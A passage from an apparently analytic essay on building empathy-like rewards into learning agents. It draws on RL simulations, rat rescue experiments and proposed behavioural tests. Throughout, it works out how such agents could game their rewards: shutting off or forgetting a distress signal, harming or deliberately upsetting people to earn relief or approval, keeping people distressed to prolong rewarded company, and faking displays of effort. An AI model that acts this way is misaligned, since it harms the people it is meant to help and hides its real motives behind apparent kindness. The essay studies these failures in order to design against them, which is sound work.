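The agent may still find a way to cut the signal later. If the signal depends on beliefs, the agent could learn to forget people, and the incentive to do so grows with the number of people it knows about. An agent that loses one point per step for each of ten people it can't help would gain ten points per step by forgetting them all. If the agent never had the chance to forget people during training, it hasn't been trained not to do so.

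### Yoshida and Man's experiments

The simulations by Yoshida and Man are the closest existing test of this design. An agent's drive is how far its energy is from the ideal level. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, running each 20 times. In the first, the agent's drive depended only on its own energy. In the second, the agent could also observe its partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't observe its partner's energy, but its drive included its partner's drive with a weight of 0.5. The fourth combined this coupling with observation. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

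The simplest world is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to a partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of turning low at each step, and then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Eating is always the better choice for a possessor that considers only itself, because passing food leaves it at risk of running low.

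Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could observe the partner's hunger, and episodes stayed short throughout training. With coupling, both agents usually lasted a long time. A possessor that also observed the partner's energy passed food more often when that energy was low.

The second world is a row of five cells, with the partner stuck at the left end and food at the right. The possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy now varies continuously. Each agent uses 0.003 units per step, a meal restores 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent's energy gets more than one unit away from the ideal level. The possessor has ample time to help, because a meal covers about 33 steps of energy use and a round trip with a delivery takes ten.

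In the third world, both agents roam a two-dimensional field, and either can feed the other when they are close. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. While both can move, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to that level and leaves it dependent on its partner. Training took 25,000 steps in the first world, a million in the second and 20 million here. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetches food and brings it back to its stranded partner, which then starts moving again.

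Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had already reported this pattern in the same three worlds. The later paper added the decoder tests, in which the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from its expression, a set of five numbers that depended on the energy level. The clearest figures come from these tests in the row of cells, and give the average number of steps for which both agents survived:

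| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and observation | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges cover two versions of observation: the possessor received either the partner's raw expression or the decoded energy level. A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats would last about 333 steps, so possessors that only observed apparently gave their partners almost no food. Coupling made a very large difference. The further gain from adding observation is less certain because the margins of error overlap (±558 for coupling alone and ±368 for the best combined version).

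The untrained decoder turned expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, yet coupled agents still kept their partners alive several times longer than uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and couldn't fully explain it. The output of a random network may still vary with the partner's energy, so that in some runs feeding the partner happened to lower the number. If so, these agents were feeding the partner to lower a number that didn't measure its hunger.

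### What the worlds left out

The coupling formula doesn't depend on where the agents are or what the possessor is attending to. When the possessor is beside the food, four cells from its starving partner, the partner's hunger counts just as much as when the two are side by side. In the two-dimensional field, moving away from its partner would not lower an agent's drive, however far it went.

The possessor couldn't escape in the decoder tests either, because it received the partner's expression at every step. The decoder was trained to reduce its errors about the possessor's own energy, not to earn reward, so training didn't encourage it to misread a hungry partner as well fed. It might have been poor at reading extreme hunger if the possessor had seldom been that hungry itself, but the possessor had no action that would make the decoder less accurate.

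Letting the episode end wasn't an attractive way for the possessor to escape. In the row of cells, letting a partner starve from the ideal level raises the partner's drive from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.5 and a reward scale of 100, the possessor loses 50 points before discounting and does not get them back when the episode ends. Uncoupled agents faced the same ending and still didn't help, so the threat of ending the episode can't explain the helping by itself.

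Coupling can therefore produce helping when only helping brings relief, but the reward formula suggests that escape would win if it were available. Suppose the possessor could draw a curtain that set the partner's part of its drive to zero. If the partner's energy is 0.5 below the ideal, the partner's drive is 0.25. Bringing the partner a meal lowers this to 0.16, which earns the possessor 4.5 points after a walk across the row. Drawing the curtain would earn 12.5 points in a single step, and the partner's later decline wouldn't reduce the possessor's reward as long as the curtain stayed closed. An ordinary learner would probably learn to draw the curtain long before it learned to deliver food.

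### Other simulated agents

None of the other simulations gives a learning agent both an unpleasant signal about someone else and an easy way to shut it off.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the idea with an agent that plans ahead but doesn't learn. In the longer of two tasks, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with food at one end and a passive partner at the other. An uncoupled agent fetches the food, eats it and idles while the partner loses energy, even if it has access to the partner's energy level. A coupled agent carries the food across and hands it over at step 9. It finishes with an energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, and its partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

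When Sanyal then switched off the coupling but left the planner unchanged, the helping stopped. It also stopped when the coupling received the wrong value for the partner's energy, unlike in Yoshida and Man's runs with an untrained decoder. This is good evidence that coupling caused the helping in this agent, but coupling wasn't always enough. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, the agent did not rescue its partner at any coupling strength, up to weighting the partner's distress equally with its own.

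Like Yoshida and Man's agent, Sanyal's couldn't escape, because its coupling doesn't weaken with distance. Sanyal also chose not to end the episode when the partner died, to avoid hidden incentives. The corridor would make a good test if the signal did fade with distance, because the food lies at the far end from the partner. The agent could then eat and get relief in the same place, and a planner that compares ten-move sequences would quickly find this option.

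An older design has the same property. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a simulated robot that estimated how a cat was doing by imagining that the two had swapped places. The robot could see only the 25 squares around it, but the program made the estimate even when the cat was out of view, so looking elsewhere made no difference. The robot could still escape by harming the cat, which removed the cat from the world and, with it, the only danger to the robot. The more selfish the robot's settings, the more often it harmed the cat. The least selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

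In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of agents that judged how others were doing by what they themselves would have earned in the same position. During training, every agent received the observations and actions of all the others, even in versions where it could see only part of the map when choosing what to do, so moving away didn't cut off the signal about how others were doing.

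Some of their agents nevertheless found ways to reduce an unpleasant signal without helping anyone. These agents lost points for earning more or less than others, and they had access to the others' true rewards. In one game, agents eat apples that grow back only near other apples, and can fire a beam that costs its target 50 points. Agents penalized for inequality almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return was −1,935. In another game, a strong penalty for being ahead led agents to stop eating altogether. Even a signal that agents can't escape by moving away works poorly if they can reduce it by making everyone equally badly off. In the apple game, agents that simply gained when others did well could earn twice the group return of agents with no social signal.

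Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, let their agent walk away. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and in some layouts a person is stuck in a large vat that the agent can smash. The agent earns a point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. It also gets an empathy reward equal to the difference between how the person would fare after the agent's action and how they would fare if it did nothing. The agent estimates this difference from its own experience of the grid, which can include getting stuck in vats.

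The agent earns no empathy reward or penalty for walking past the vat, because doing so changes nothing for the person. Although it could have walked past, it still rescued the person in 99.7% of episodes in the layout that required the longest detour, compared with 3.5% for an agent that cared only about the goal. But the signal in this experiment isn't aversive. The agent loses no reward when it comes across someone in trouble, so it has nothing to escape from.

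A designer might well prefer to reward the agent for how much better off the person is than they would have been without it. With a crying person, leaving would earn 0 and successful comfort would earn something positive, so even a modestly skilled agent would do better by helping if the effort weren't too great. An agent that stared at the ceiling while a relative consoled the person would get no credit, because the person would have recovered anyway. Frightening the person before comforting them would count against the agent. But the agent needs a good estimate of what would have happened without it, which is much easier to get for a motionless figure in a vat than for a person in tears.

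The same experiments show how easily an environment's layout can make self-interested behavior look like kindness. In one version, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, so the agent with no empathy reward smashed it to get through and "rescued" the person in 98.7% of episodes.

Language models can also ignore someone in trouble by continuing with other work. In a test in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a message from another AI agent working on a mathematical proof, and could either reply or continue its own work. The message came in five versions that expressed different amounts of distress, and the model made 150 decisions on each. It almost never replied when the other agent expressed moderate frustration or less, but almost always did when the agent described itself as stuck, frustrated or demoralized.

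The model could easily have ignored the message, so the replies suggest that a pretrained model may respond to strong distress even when it has an alternative. They don't show what the model would learn from relief, because the probe ended once the model chose. It would have heard no more from the other agent whether it replied or not.

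## Adding a reason to stay: evidence from rats, and rewards for contact and approval

So far, the designer has kept the agent from leaving by blocking escape, penalizing it or making it useless. Another approach is to let the agent leave but reward it for going to the person. The simulations did not test this, but experiments on rats come closer. Several research groups have let a rat free another rat from a tube, and two of them also gave the first rat a dark room to retreat to.

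### The trapped cagemate

The best-known experiment is by Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one rat of each pair in a tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam around it. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door over, but nobody had taught it how. If the free rat took too long, an experimenter opened the door partway so the trapped rat could get out. The two rats then spent the last third of the session together. Each pair had 12 daily sessions.

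Science in the Classroom's *Rats to the rescue!*, an annotated edition of the paper, reports that 23 of the 30 free rats became regular openers, taking about seven days on average to learn. Only 5 of 40 control rats did. The controls had an empty tube, a tube with a toy rat inside, or an empty tube and a second rat loose behind a perforated divider. Rats with a trapped cagemate spent more time near the tube than the controls did. The arena had no exit, but a rat bothered by its cagemate's distress could have kept to the walls.

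To find out whether the free rats wanted company, the experimenters changed the arena so that the trapped rat could get out only into a separate compartment. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate for about a month, but stopped when the tube was empty. In another version, the free rat could open two tubes, one holding its cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, it opened both about equally fast, and it left its cagemate one and a half chips on average.

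Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats free a cagemate to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". In an arena with no exit, a rat would open the door whether it cared about its cagemate or sought its own relief.

### An arena with an exit

Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present*, added a dark compartment to this arena. The free rat could go there to get away from both its trapped cagemate and the light, which rats dislike. A control group had the same arena with the compartment's door closed. All the rats were adolescents.

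Every free rat learned to open the tube except one, which was in the group with an exit. Rats with an exit took significantly longer to open the tube. Carvalheiro and colleagues concluded that adolescent rats help even when they can escape without helping.

An agent that wanted only to stop sensing distress should have stopped helping once it found the exit. These rats only slowed down, so they probably had another reason to open the tube, unless they could still hear and smell their cagemate from the dark compartment and got little relief there. The delay isn't good evidence that they were seeking relief either, because a rat that likes the dark will spend time in a dark compartment whether or not another rat is in distress outside.

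The free rat opened the tube sooner when the two rats explored more, but the trapped rat's struggling made no difference to how soon it did so. Carvalheiro and colleagues took this as a sign that positive emotional states contribute to helping. The lack of an effect from struggling fits poorly with the idea that rats help to relieve their own distress, since a free rat should then open the tube sooner when its cagemate struggles harder.

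### Separating the exit from the company

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, used 108 male rats and separately varied the free rat's access to an exit and to company. Their apparatus had three chambers in a row. The trapped rat was in a tube in the left chamber. The free rat started in the middle chamber, where it could see the trapped rat through a transparent wall and smell and hear it through small holes. The right chamber was dark and behind an opaque wall. To open the tube, the free rat had to touch a sensor five times, pausing between touches.

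Each experiment had 28 free rats. Once they had opened the tube, 14 of them could enter the left-hand chamber and meet the rat they had freed, while the other 14 couldn't. The dark room stayed shut in the first experiment, but in the second the rats could go in and out as they liked. Testing lasted nine days. If a rat didn't open the tube within 15 minutes, Han and colleagues recorded its time as 900 seconds.

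| Average seconds to open the tube | Contact, all days | No contact, days 1–3 | No contact, days 4–6 | No contact, days 7–9 | No contact, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room shut | 62 | 284 | 531 | 754 | 523 |
| Dark room open | 77 | 236 | 359 | 622 | 406 |

Rats that could go in afterwards kept taking about a minute to open the tube. Rats that couldn't go in took longer and longer. By the last day, 73% of those with the dark room shut weren't opening the tube at all, compared with 50% of those with the dark room open. The rats with the dark room open also began to skip openings later, around the sixth day instead of the third.

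When the dark room was open, the rats without contact opened the tube almost two minutes sooner on average. If the dark room had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. This is evidence against the rule that exits simply prevent helping, which predicts that both groups would open the tube less readily. The rats with contact did take about 15 seconds longer, as in Carvalheiro's experiment, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the evidence for this effect is weaker.

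Han and colleagues think the dark room affected the two groups differently. The rats without contact often froze in sessions where they were slow to open the tube or left it shut, and they spent four times as long in the dark room as the rats with contact did. Resting there may have lowered their distress enough for them to carry on. The rats with contact used the dark room more as extra space, exploring its walls and running in and out, so it mainly distracted them.

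This fits the 2011 paper's remark that an animal that catches another's distress can become too frightened to move unless it calms down. Ben-Ami Bartal's group later reported in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) that rats helped most when moderately aroused, and less when their stress was lower or higher.

An artificial agent doesn't work like this unless someone builds it to. A penalty of ten points a step lowers its return without making it freeze, so it doesn't need a place to calm down. For the designer, it may matter more that going to the dark room didn't end the session. A rat that came back found the tube still shut and had the rest of the 15 minutes to open it. Even rats that left the tube shut spent most of their time in the middle chamber. In the worked example, by contrast, an agent that left the crying person stayed away until the scene was over.

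### Chocolate and darkness

Before the tests, Han and colleagues put chocolate in the tube, and over 16 days hungry rats learned that touching the sensor let them into the left-hand chamber, where they could find food. In the tests, the rats without contact got neither access nor food when they touched the sensor. Animals usually stop doing something that is no longer rewarded, so these rats might have slowed down even if they had no interest in meeting another rat. The rats with contact could still enter a chamber where they used to find food.

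Each free rat also faced four kinds of tube, which held a familiar rat, an unfamiliar rat, a toy rat, or nothing. In both experiments, rats were slightly quicker to open tubes with no live rat inside, taking 279 seconds against 306 with the dark room shut, and 211 against 271 with it open. The averages in the table combine all four kinds, so half the data come from tubes with no rat to help. The dark room therefore sustained a habit of touching the sensor that was only partly helping.

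The free rats evidently noticed whether the tube held a live rat. When it did, they usually went straight to the holes and sniffed, instead of walking around first. But the left-hand chamber was attractive in itself. Even when the tube held no live rat, nearly 80% of the free rats climbed a platform beside the tube or went inside it on one day that Han and colleagues checked on video.

Food training doesn't necessarily have this effect. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, also taught rats to open the tube beforehand and tested them with food in it. Their rats opened the tube more often and faster when it held a cagemate than when it was empty.

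The dark room may have been pleasant for reasons unrelated to the trapped rat, and it gave the animals more space. The comparison is also between two experiments on different rats, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result. We can reasonably conclude that a retreat doesn't always reduce helping, but the evidence that it can increase helping is weak.

In a third experiment, rats that had earlier been in the tube became the free rats, with the dark room open. Having been trapped didn't make them quicker to help. Those with contact took 109 seconds on average, compared with 76 over the same number of days in the second experiment. This is slight evidence against the hope that an agent will help more readily if it has been through the same trouble. However, Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rats that had been soaked in water were quicker to rescue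 a soaked companion.

### Empathy, relief or company

Researchers were arguing about rats' motives long before the experiments that put rats in tubes. Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat in the air and let another lower it by pressing a bar. Rats with a suspended companion pressed more and more often, while control rats pressed little or soon stopped. A year later, Lavery and Foley published a reply called "Altruism or arousal in the rat?" According to *Why help others?*, a 2023 review, their rats learned to press a bar to help a screaming, suspended rat, but also to turn off a recording of the screams.

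Stopping a recording helps nobody, so relief from an unpleasant sound can evidently reinforce the same action that helps a live rat. Similarly, an agent might bring someone a blanket because doing so stops the noise. But Lavery and Foley's result doesn't establish that relief was the only motive when a live rat was hanging there.

The drug experiment in the 2016 study is a better test of whether distress matters at all. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug became less likely to free a cagemate, so some unpleasant arousal seems to be necessary. *Helping Behavior in Rats* (2018) rightly treats this as support for emotionally motivated helping. But we would expect the same result if rats opened the tube only to feel better, because the drug would already have made them feel better.

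Both accounts assume that being in the tube is distressing. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, a 2024 replication, disputes this. In the 2011 experiment, researchers heard alarm calls in 13% of sampled recordings when a rat was trapped and in 3% to 5% when the tube was empty or held a toy. With a trapped rat, the figure was 20% to 27% in the first three days, before most rats had learned to open the door. So the trapped rats were probably distressed at first, but it is less clear that they still were once their cagemates reliably let them out.

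The main rival explanation is that a free rat opens the tube to get company. The nine rats that kept opening it without contact in 2011 had spent the previous 12 days in an arena where opening it brought company. In 2014, Silberberg and colleagues tested rats that began without contact, and these rats opened the tube less and less. They opened it faster once they could meet the freed rat, and kept opening it when contact was no longer possible. The month of opening in 2011 may therefore have carried over from the first 12 days. Hachiga and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between releasing a trapped rat and joining one that was already free, and the rats chose each about equally often.

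The best evidence against this explanation comes from rats in water. In experiments by Cox and Reichel (2020), a rat on a dry platform could pull a chain that released a wet rat into a compartment the helper couldn't reach. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, reports that the rats still rescued each other. *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior* (2024) used the same kind of apparatus with water ten centimetres deep, which is more obviously unpleasant than a tube. But Cox and Reichel's rats were willing to work harder when the rescue led to contact.

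Rats may open the box partly out of habit. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, first let rats free a companion over several weeks, then gave the eight best openers an empty box for 12 days, and they kept opening it. Rats that started with an empty box or a toy hardly opened it, and opened it only modestly when it later held a rat. Silva and colleagues suggest that a trapped rat starts the learning and that the behavior then partly sustains itself. They found no correlation between how fast a rat opened the box and how much time it then spent with the other rat, which is some evidence against company as the motive. In a smaller comparison, Bernal-Gamboa (2019), in *Conducta de ayuda en ratas*, found that rats with long training opened the container in test sessions and rats with short training didn't.

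The averages also hide how rats given the same training can split into two quite different groups. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025), 14 of 32 free rats became regular openers, opening the tube about ten times each over two weeks. The other 18 almost never opened it.

The best-supported explanation is that rats open the tube for company, since rats in several laboratories opened it less when they couldn't meet the rat inside. Distress probably contributes, because calming the helper reduces helping. It is not known whether any rat wants the other to be better off, regardless of the benefit to itself. Batson and other psychologists have tried to settle the same question in people by varying how easily they can escape.

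For a designer, which of these motives truly drove the rats matters less than the fact that they had something to gain by approaching. A trapped rat is attractive company as well as unpleasant to be near, while the crying person in the designer's setup is so far only unpleasant.

### Paying for company

Byrnes says people attend to suffering friends partly because they have a drive to think about and interact with others. *Social drives 1* treats this drive as separate from sympathy, with its own circuit in the brain. A designer could copy the drive by giving the agent *c* points for every step it spends in the room with the person.

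In the twenty-step example with a signal based on the senses, leaving takes two steps and now earns −2 + 2*c*. Help that works half the time earns −13 + 20*c*, with *c* counted twenty times because the agent stays in the room for every step. Helping is better than leaving if *c* is above about 0.61. Adding *c* per step has the same effect on this choice as a penalty of 18*c* for leaving.

The agent can still do better by looking away, which earns −1 + 20*c*. To prevent this, the designer has to reward only the steps in which the agent attends to the person. Looking away then earns −1 + *c*, and helping is better if *c* is above about 0.63.

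A reward for company gives the agent a reason to stay, but no reason to do anything once it is there. Staying and doing nothing earns −20 + 20*c*, and helping earns seven points more whatever the value of *c*. Those seven points come entirely from the aversive signal. If the effort of helping subtracts more than seven points, the agent will sit beside the crying person and collect the reward for company without helping.

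The problem gets worse if people leave once they feel better, because the agent's time with them then ends when the crying does. Each step with the person is worth *c* − 1, whatever the agent is doing. If *c* is below 1, the agent should end the time together as quickly as possible, by walking out. If *c* is above 1, it should prolong that time by not helping. No value of *c* makes helping the best choice, and an agent trained this way might learn to keep people upset and in need of it.

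The tube experiments avoid this because the free rat gets proper contact only by opening the tube. A designer can do something similar by rewarding company only after the person has calmed down. If the agent earns *h* points for each step it spends with a calm person who was crying earlier, reliable help earns −6 + 14*h*, which is better than leaving once *h* is above about 0.29. If help works only half the time, *h* has to be above about 1.57.

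Company also has to compete with other rewards. In a 2011 experiment, rats seemed to value freeing a cagemate about as much as chocolate when opening either tube took the same effort. In *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation* (2021), rats had to work harder and harder for each reward until they gave up. They worked harder for sugar than for contact or for freeing a cagemate. An agent that stays for company when there is little else to do may leave when a better reward is available elsewhere.

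### Paying for approval

Byrnes gives approval a larger role than company. He divides the rewards from the brain's compassion circuit according to whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us. Approval Reward, unlike sympathy, is a response to how a friend, or someone we admire, feels about us. It makes us want credit for helping and dread blame for causing harm.

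People often feel better after helping someone than they did before they knew anyone was in trouble. Relief can't explain this, because the end of a penalty can only return them to where they started, so Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval. People don't need an audience at that moment, since imagining one is enough. An artificial agent that gets approval only from an observer's rating has no such reason to help when nobody is there to rate it.

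Suppose the agent receives *R* points when a comforted person thanks it. If help works half the time, helping earns −13 + *R*/2 points, so *R* must exceed 22 for helping to beat leaving. As with a reward for relief alone, the agent could also gain by upsetting a contented person and then comforting them, if *R* exceeds 26 and the person doesn't realise who caused the trouble.

The range between these limits moves as the agent gets better at helping. For an agent whose help always works, *R* must be above 4 to make helping better than leaving, and below 6 to keep the agent from causing distress. If a designer set *R* to 23 for a clumsy agent and the agent then became skilled, it would gain a net 17 points for each person it upset and then consoled. The designer would have to lower *R* as the agent improved, or withhold it when the agent caused the distress.

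Approval can reward the appearance of compassion instead of its results. Byrnes discusses the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, a joking name for people's tendency to blame anyone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't solve it completely, even if they made it less bad. He explains this by saying that people always watch for signs of who would care if they were in trouble. They therefore see someone who deals with a sufferer in a relaxed, businesslike way and then leaves as uncaring, but give credit to someone who fails and weeps on live television about having done everything possible. An agent trained on approval could learn to put on a similar display, since a show of effort is easier to produce than a recovery.

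Byrnes's explanation also implies that approval can encourage escape. If Alice doesn't know that Bob is suffering, or is abroad and can't help, observers learn nothing about how much she cares, so they don't blame her. An agent that expects to fail at comforting someone therefore does better by never being seen with them, which avoids both the crying and the blame. To counter this, the designer would have to penalise the agent when it could have helped someone and didn't, which requires someone to find out about those cases.

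An agent rewarded for approval depends on what people express. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about another person's feelings can be manipulated by someone who fakes those feelings well, and that this applies to approval as well as sympathy. A person could withhold thanks until the agent did something unrelated to their welfare. The agent might also learn to help people who praise it often and avoid those too ill or upset to do so.

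### Attention and love

Another of Byrnes's candidates is the involuntary attention that comes with anxiety, which isn't a reward. A designer could imitate it by directing the agent's attention to the most distressed person in view.

This forced attention keeps the agent from looking away, but if the agent can leave, it may simply learn to leave sooner. If it can't leave or help, it will have to keep watching. Some of the rats in Han's experiments that no longer opened the tube still spent much of their time by the holes nearest the trapped rat, so they were paying attention without helping.

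Love, the remaining candidate, would give the agent a reason to stay with particular people and care about them long-term. Byrnes lists it as a drive separate from sympathy but doesn't explain here how it works. The obvious risk is favouritism, and rats show something like it. Ben-Ami Bartal's group reported in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014) that 33 of 47 rats came to regularly free a trapped rat from a strain they knew, compared with 5 of 24 when the strain was unfamiliar. Alarm calls didn't differ between the two groups, so the unfamiliar rats don't seem to have been less distressed.

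An agent with a reward for closeness might similarly neglect strangers, or try to stop the people it is attached to from leaving. The first problem may be easier to deal with, since rats free members of another strain if they have lived with them. A designer could train the agent among many kinds of people, though it would still meet unfamiliar ones.

### Learning to enjoy someone's happiness

A designer might try to teach a second reward instead of building it in. In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel ran four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States to test whether people can learn to value someone else's happiness. They proposed that if people regularly get a reward when someone else is happy, that happiness may itself start to feel good, much as a dog learns to salivate at a bell that comes before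 food.

Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes a procedure in which participants watched a cartoon character go through ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show what the participant had gained or lost. The character's happy moments came with gains for some participants, and the pairing was reversed for others.

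Participants then saw the same character in new scenes, with no money involved. Those who had gained from the character's happiness reported more empathy. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and choosing a card the character liked sometimes meant losing points. Those who had gained earlier were more likely than the others to choose it anyway, or at least hesitated longer before choosing a different one. Wachtel calls the effect subtle.

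They applied what they had learned to situations they hadn't seen before, so they seem to have learned to value the character's happiness and not just a particular smile or scene. A designer would want the same from an agent, since a reward for smiles would miss the happiness of someone who never smiles.

The same procedure could just as well produce an agent that dislikes other people's happiness. If the agent works in a setting where it gains when people lose, it will learn that their misery predicts reward. Wachtel makes the milder point that empathy may be harder to form in competitive settings. The designer therefore has to examine every reward the agent receives around people, including those unrelated to empathy.

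How long such learning lasts is also uncertain. Participants still cared about the character after the payments ended. On Byrnes's view of unlearning, the association should fade if the character's happiness continued to bring the participant nothing. In an agent, the sympathy signal could then sustain the concern, if the designer has made that signal also reward another's happiness.

Rewarding an agent for happiness doesn't by itself lead it to approach unhappy people. Suppose it earns *h* points for every step in which it senses someone happy, and there is a party in the next room. Leaving the crying person to join the party earns −2 + 18*h*. Staying to comfort the person, even if this always works, earns −6 + 14*h*. The party is better by 4 + 4*h*, so raising *h* strengthens the incentive to leave. To favour comforting, the reward has to depend on the happiness of the person who was crying,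 wherever the agent is.

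## Testing whether the agent learned to help or to seek relief

The first sign of success will probably be a high rate of helping in training, whichever rewards the designer chooses. Suppose the agent brings a crying person a blanket in 95 of 100 trials in a closed room, where it can't look away, leave or silence them. An agent that wants relief and one that wants the person to feel better would both do this, so another thousand trials in the same room wouldn't tell them apart.

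The agent may also fetch the blanket out of habit when someone cries in the training room, without expecting either relief or recovery. People may have such habits too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes Gęsiarz and Crockett's proposal that people sometimes help because helping was rewarded in the past, even when it no longer is.

Four tests can help distinguish these dispositions: opening a free exit, separating suffering from its visible signs, switching the signal off, and letting the agent choose whether to find out about the distress. The table gives the predictions for an agent whose signal depends on its senses, with one row for each half of the second test.

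| Test | Relief-seeking | Habit tied to the training room | Care about the person's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free exit opens | leaves | keeps helping | keeps helping |
| Crying without suffering (a recording) | silences it | fetches the blanket | ignores it, once it knows |
| Suffering without crying | does nothing | does nothing | helps |
| The signal is off | stops helping | keeps helping | keeps helping |
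| The agent can choose whether to find out | avoids finding out | has no preference | finds out, if it can help |

The exit and signal-off tests can't distinguish habit from care. Repeating them in an unfamiliar room helps, because a habit tied to the old room should weaken there. The agent must still be able to find a blanket in the new room.

The agent should not learn during the tests. If it leaves on the third trial and the relief reinforces leaving, by the hundredth trial the designer is measuring what it learned during the tests. The designer should also score what happens to the person, because an agent that leaves to fetch a nurse is helping.

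### Opening the door

The first test is a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, in which students watched a woman apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some had to keep watching and others could leave. Students whom the experimenters had led to empathise with her tended to offer even when they could leave, which suggests that they wanted more than an end to their own discomfort.

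The test works on an artificial agent only if it knows what a door does. A relief-seeking agent trained only in a locked room may keep fetching blankets because it hasn't learned that the corridor is quiet. The designer can first have the agent use doors for ordinary errands when nobody is crying, so that it learns where they lead without getting relief from leaving someone.

Helping should also require little sacrifice during the test. When Batson's group told students that the shocks they would take in the woman's place would be clearly painful, even those who reported a lot of empathy behaved as people seeking relief would. They may still have cared about her but cared more about avoiding the shocks.

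The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the deeper objection that Batson's reasoning requires people to believe that leaving will end their distress. Someone who walks out on their own mother in trouble will keep thinking about her. If the empathetic students expected something similar, helping was their only way to get relief, so students seeking relief would help whether or not they could leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the sufferer out of mind. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected forgetting to be easy.

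A designer can check more directly whether the penalty stops when the agent leaves through the open door by looking at the agent's reward record. If the penalty continues, leaving brings no relief, so an agent that stays to help could be motivated by either relief or care.

### Separating suffering from its signs

In training, suffering and crying nearly always occur together. The designer can separate the two by playing a recording of crying from a loudspeaker that the agent has watched someone install. The agent needs to know that the sound is a recording, since an agent that mistakes it for a person may go to help because it cares. Rats that silenced recorded screams may have made the same mistake.

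The other half of the test needs someone who is in pain but makes no sound. The agent might see them fall, or read a reliable message that they are hurt. An agent that does nothing may not have understood that the person is in pain, so the designer should check separately that it can tell this from the same evidence.

A sharper version of the test offers two buttons that take equal effort to press. One mutes the person's crying but doesn't reduce their pain. The other delivers a painkiller that works immediately, although the person keeps sobbing for a few minutes. An agent seeking relief from the sound should choose the mute button, and one that cares about the person should choose the painkiller. But an agent seeking relief from its own belief that someone is in pain would also choose the painkiller, so this version detects relief-seeking only when the agent's unpleasant signal depends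 on its senses.

### Switching the signal off

It's unclear what switching the signal off would mean, because in many training programs the reward goes only to the learning algorithm and the policy never receives it as an input. If such an agent has stopped learning, it will keep helping in 95 of 100 trials after the penalty is removed, whether it learned to help or to seek relief.

The test makes sense if the agent uses the penalty signal while it acts. For example, the policy might receive the current penalty as an input, or the agent might choose actions by predicting future penalties. The designer can then set the current or predicted penalty to zero but leave the camera and microphone working, so that the agent can still detect that the person is crying. If the agent could detect the crying only through the penalty, even an agent that cares would stop helping when the penalty was set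 to zero.

Alternatively, the designer can remove the penalty and let learning continue, but then only the first few trials are informative. Avoidance can outlast the danger by hundreds of trials, and a helping habit might last as long. Care might also fade, if Byrnes is right about how people unlearn desires. An agent that helps for a month and then stops could therefore have been helping out of either habit or care.

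The closest animal experiment is in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*. Rats on a high dose of an anti-anxiety drug opened the tube for a trapped cagemate on an average of 1.0 of 12 days, compared with 4.0 for rats injected with saline and 5.7 for rats with no injection. Drugged rats opened a tube of chocolate on 5.0 days, so the drug hadn't just made them too sleepy or clumsy to work the door. A designer who zeroes one of an agent's inputs needs a similar control, because the agent may stop helping if the change has broken it.

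These rats received the drug before every session, including the first, so the experiment shows that calming a rat interferes with its learning to free a cagemate. It doesn't show whether the drug would stop a rat that already freed cagemates regularly.

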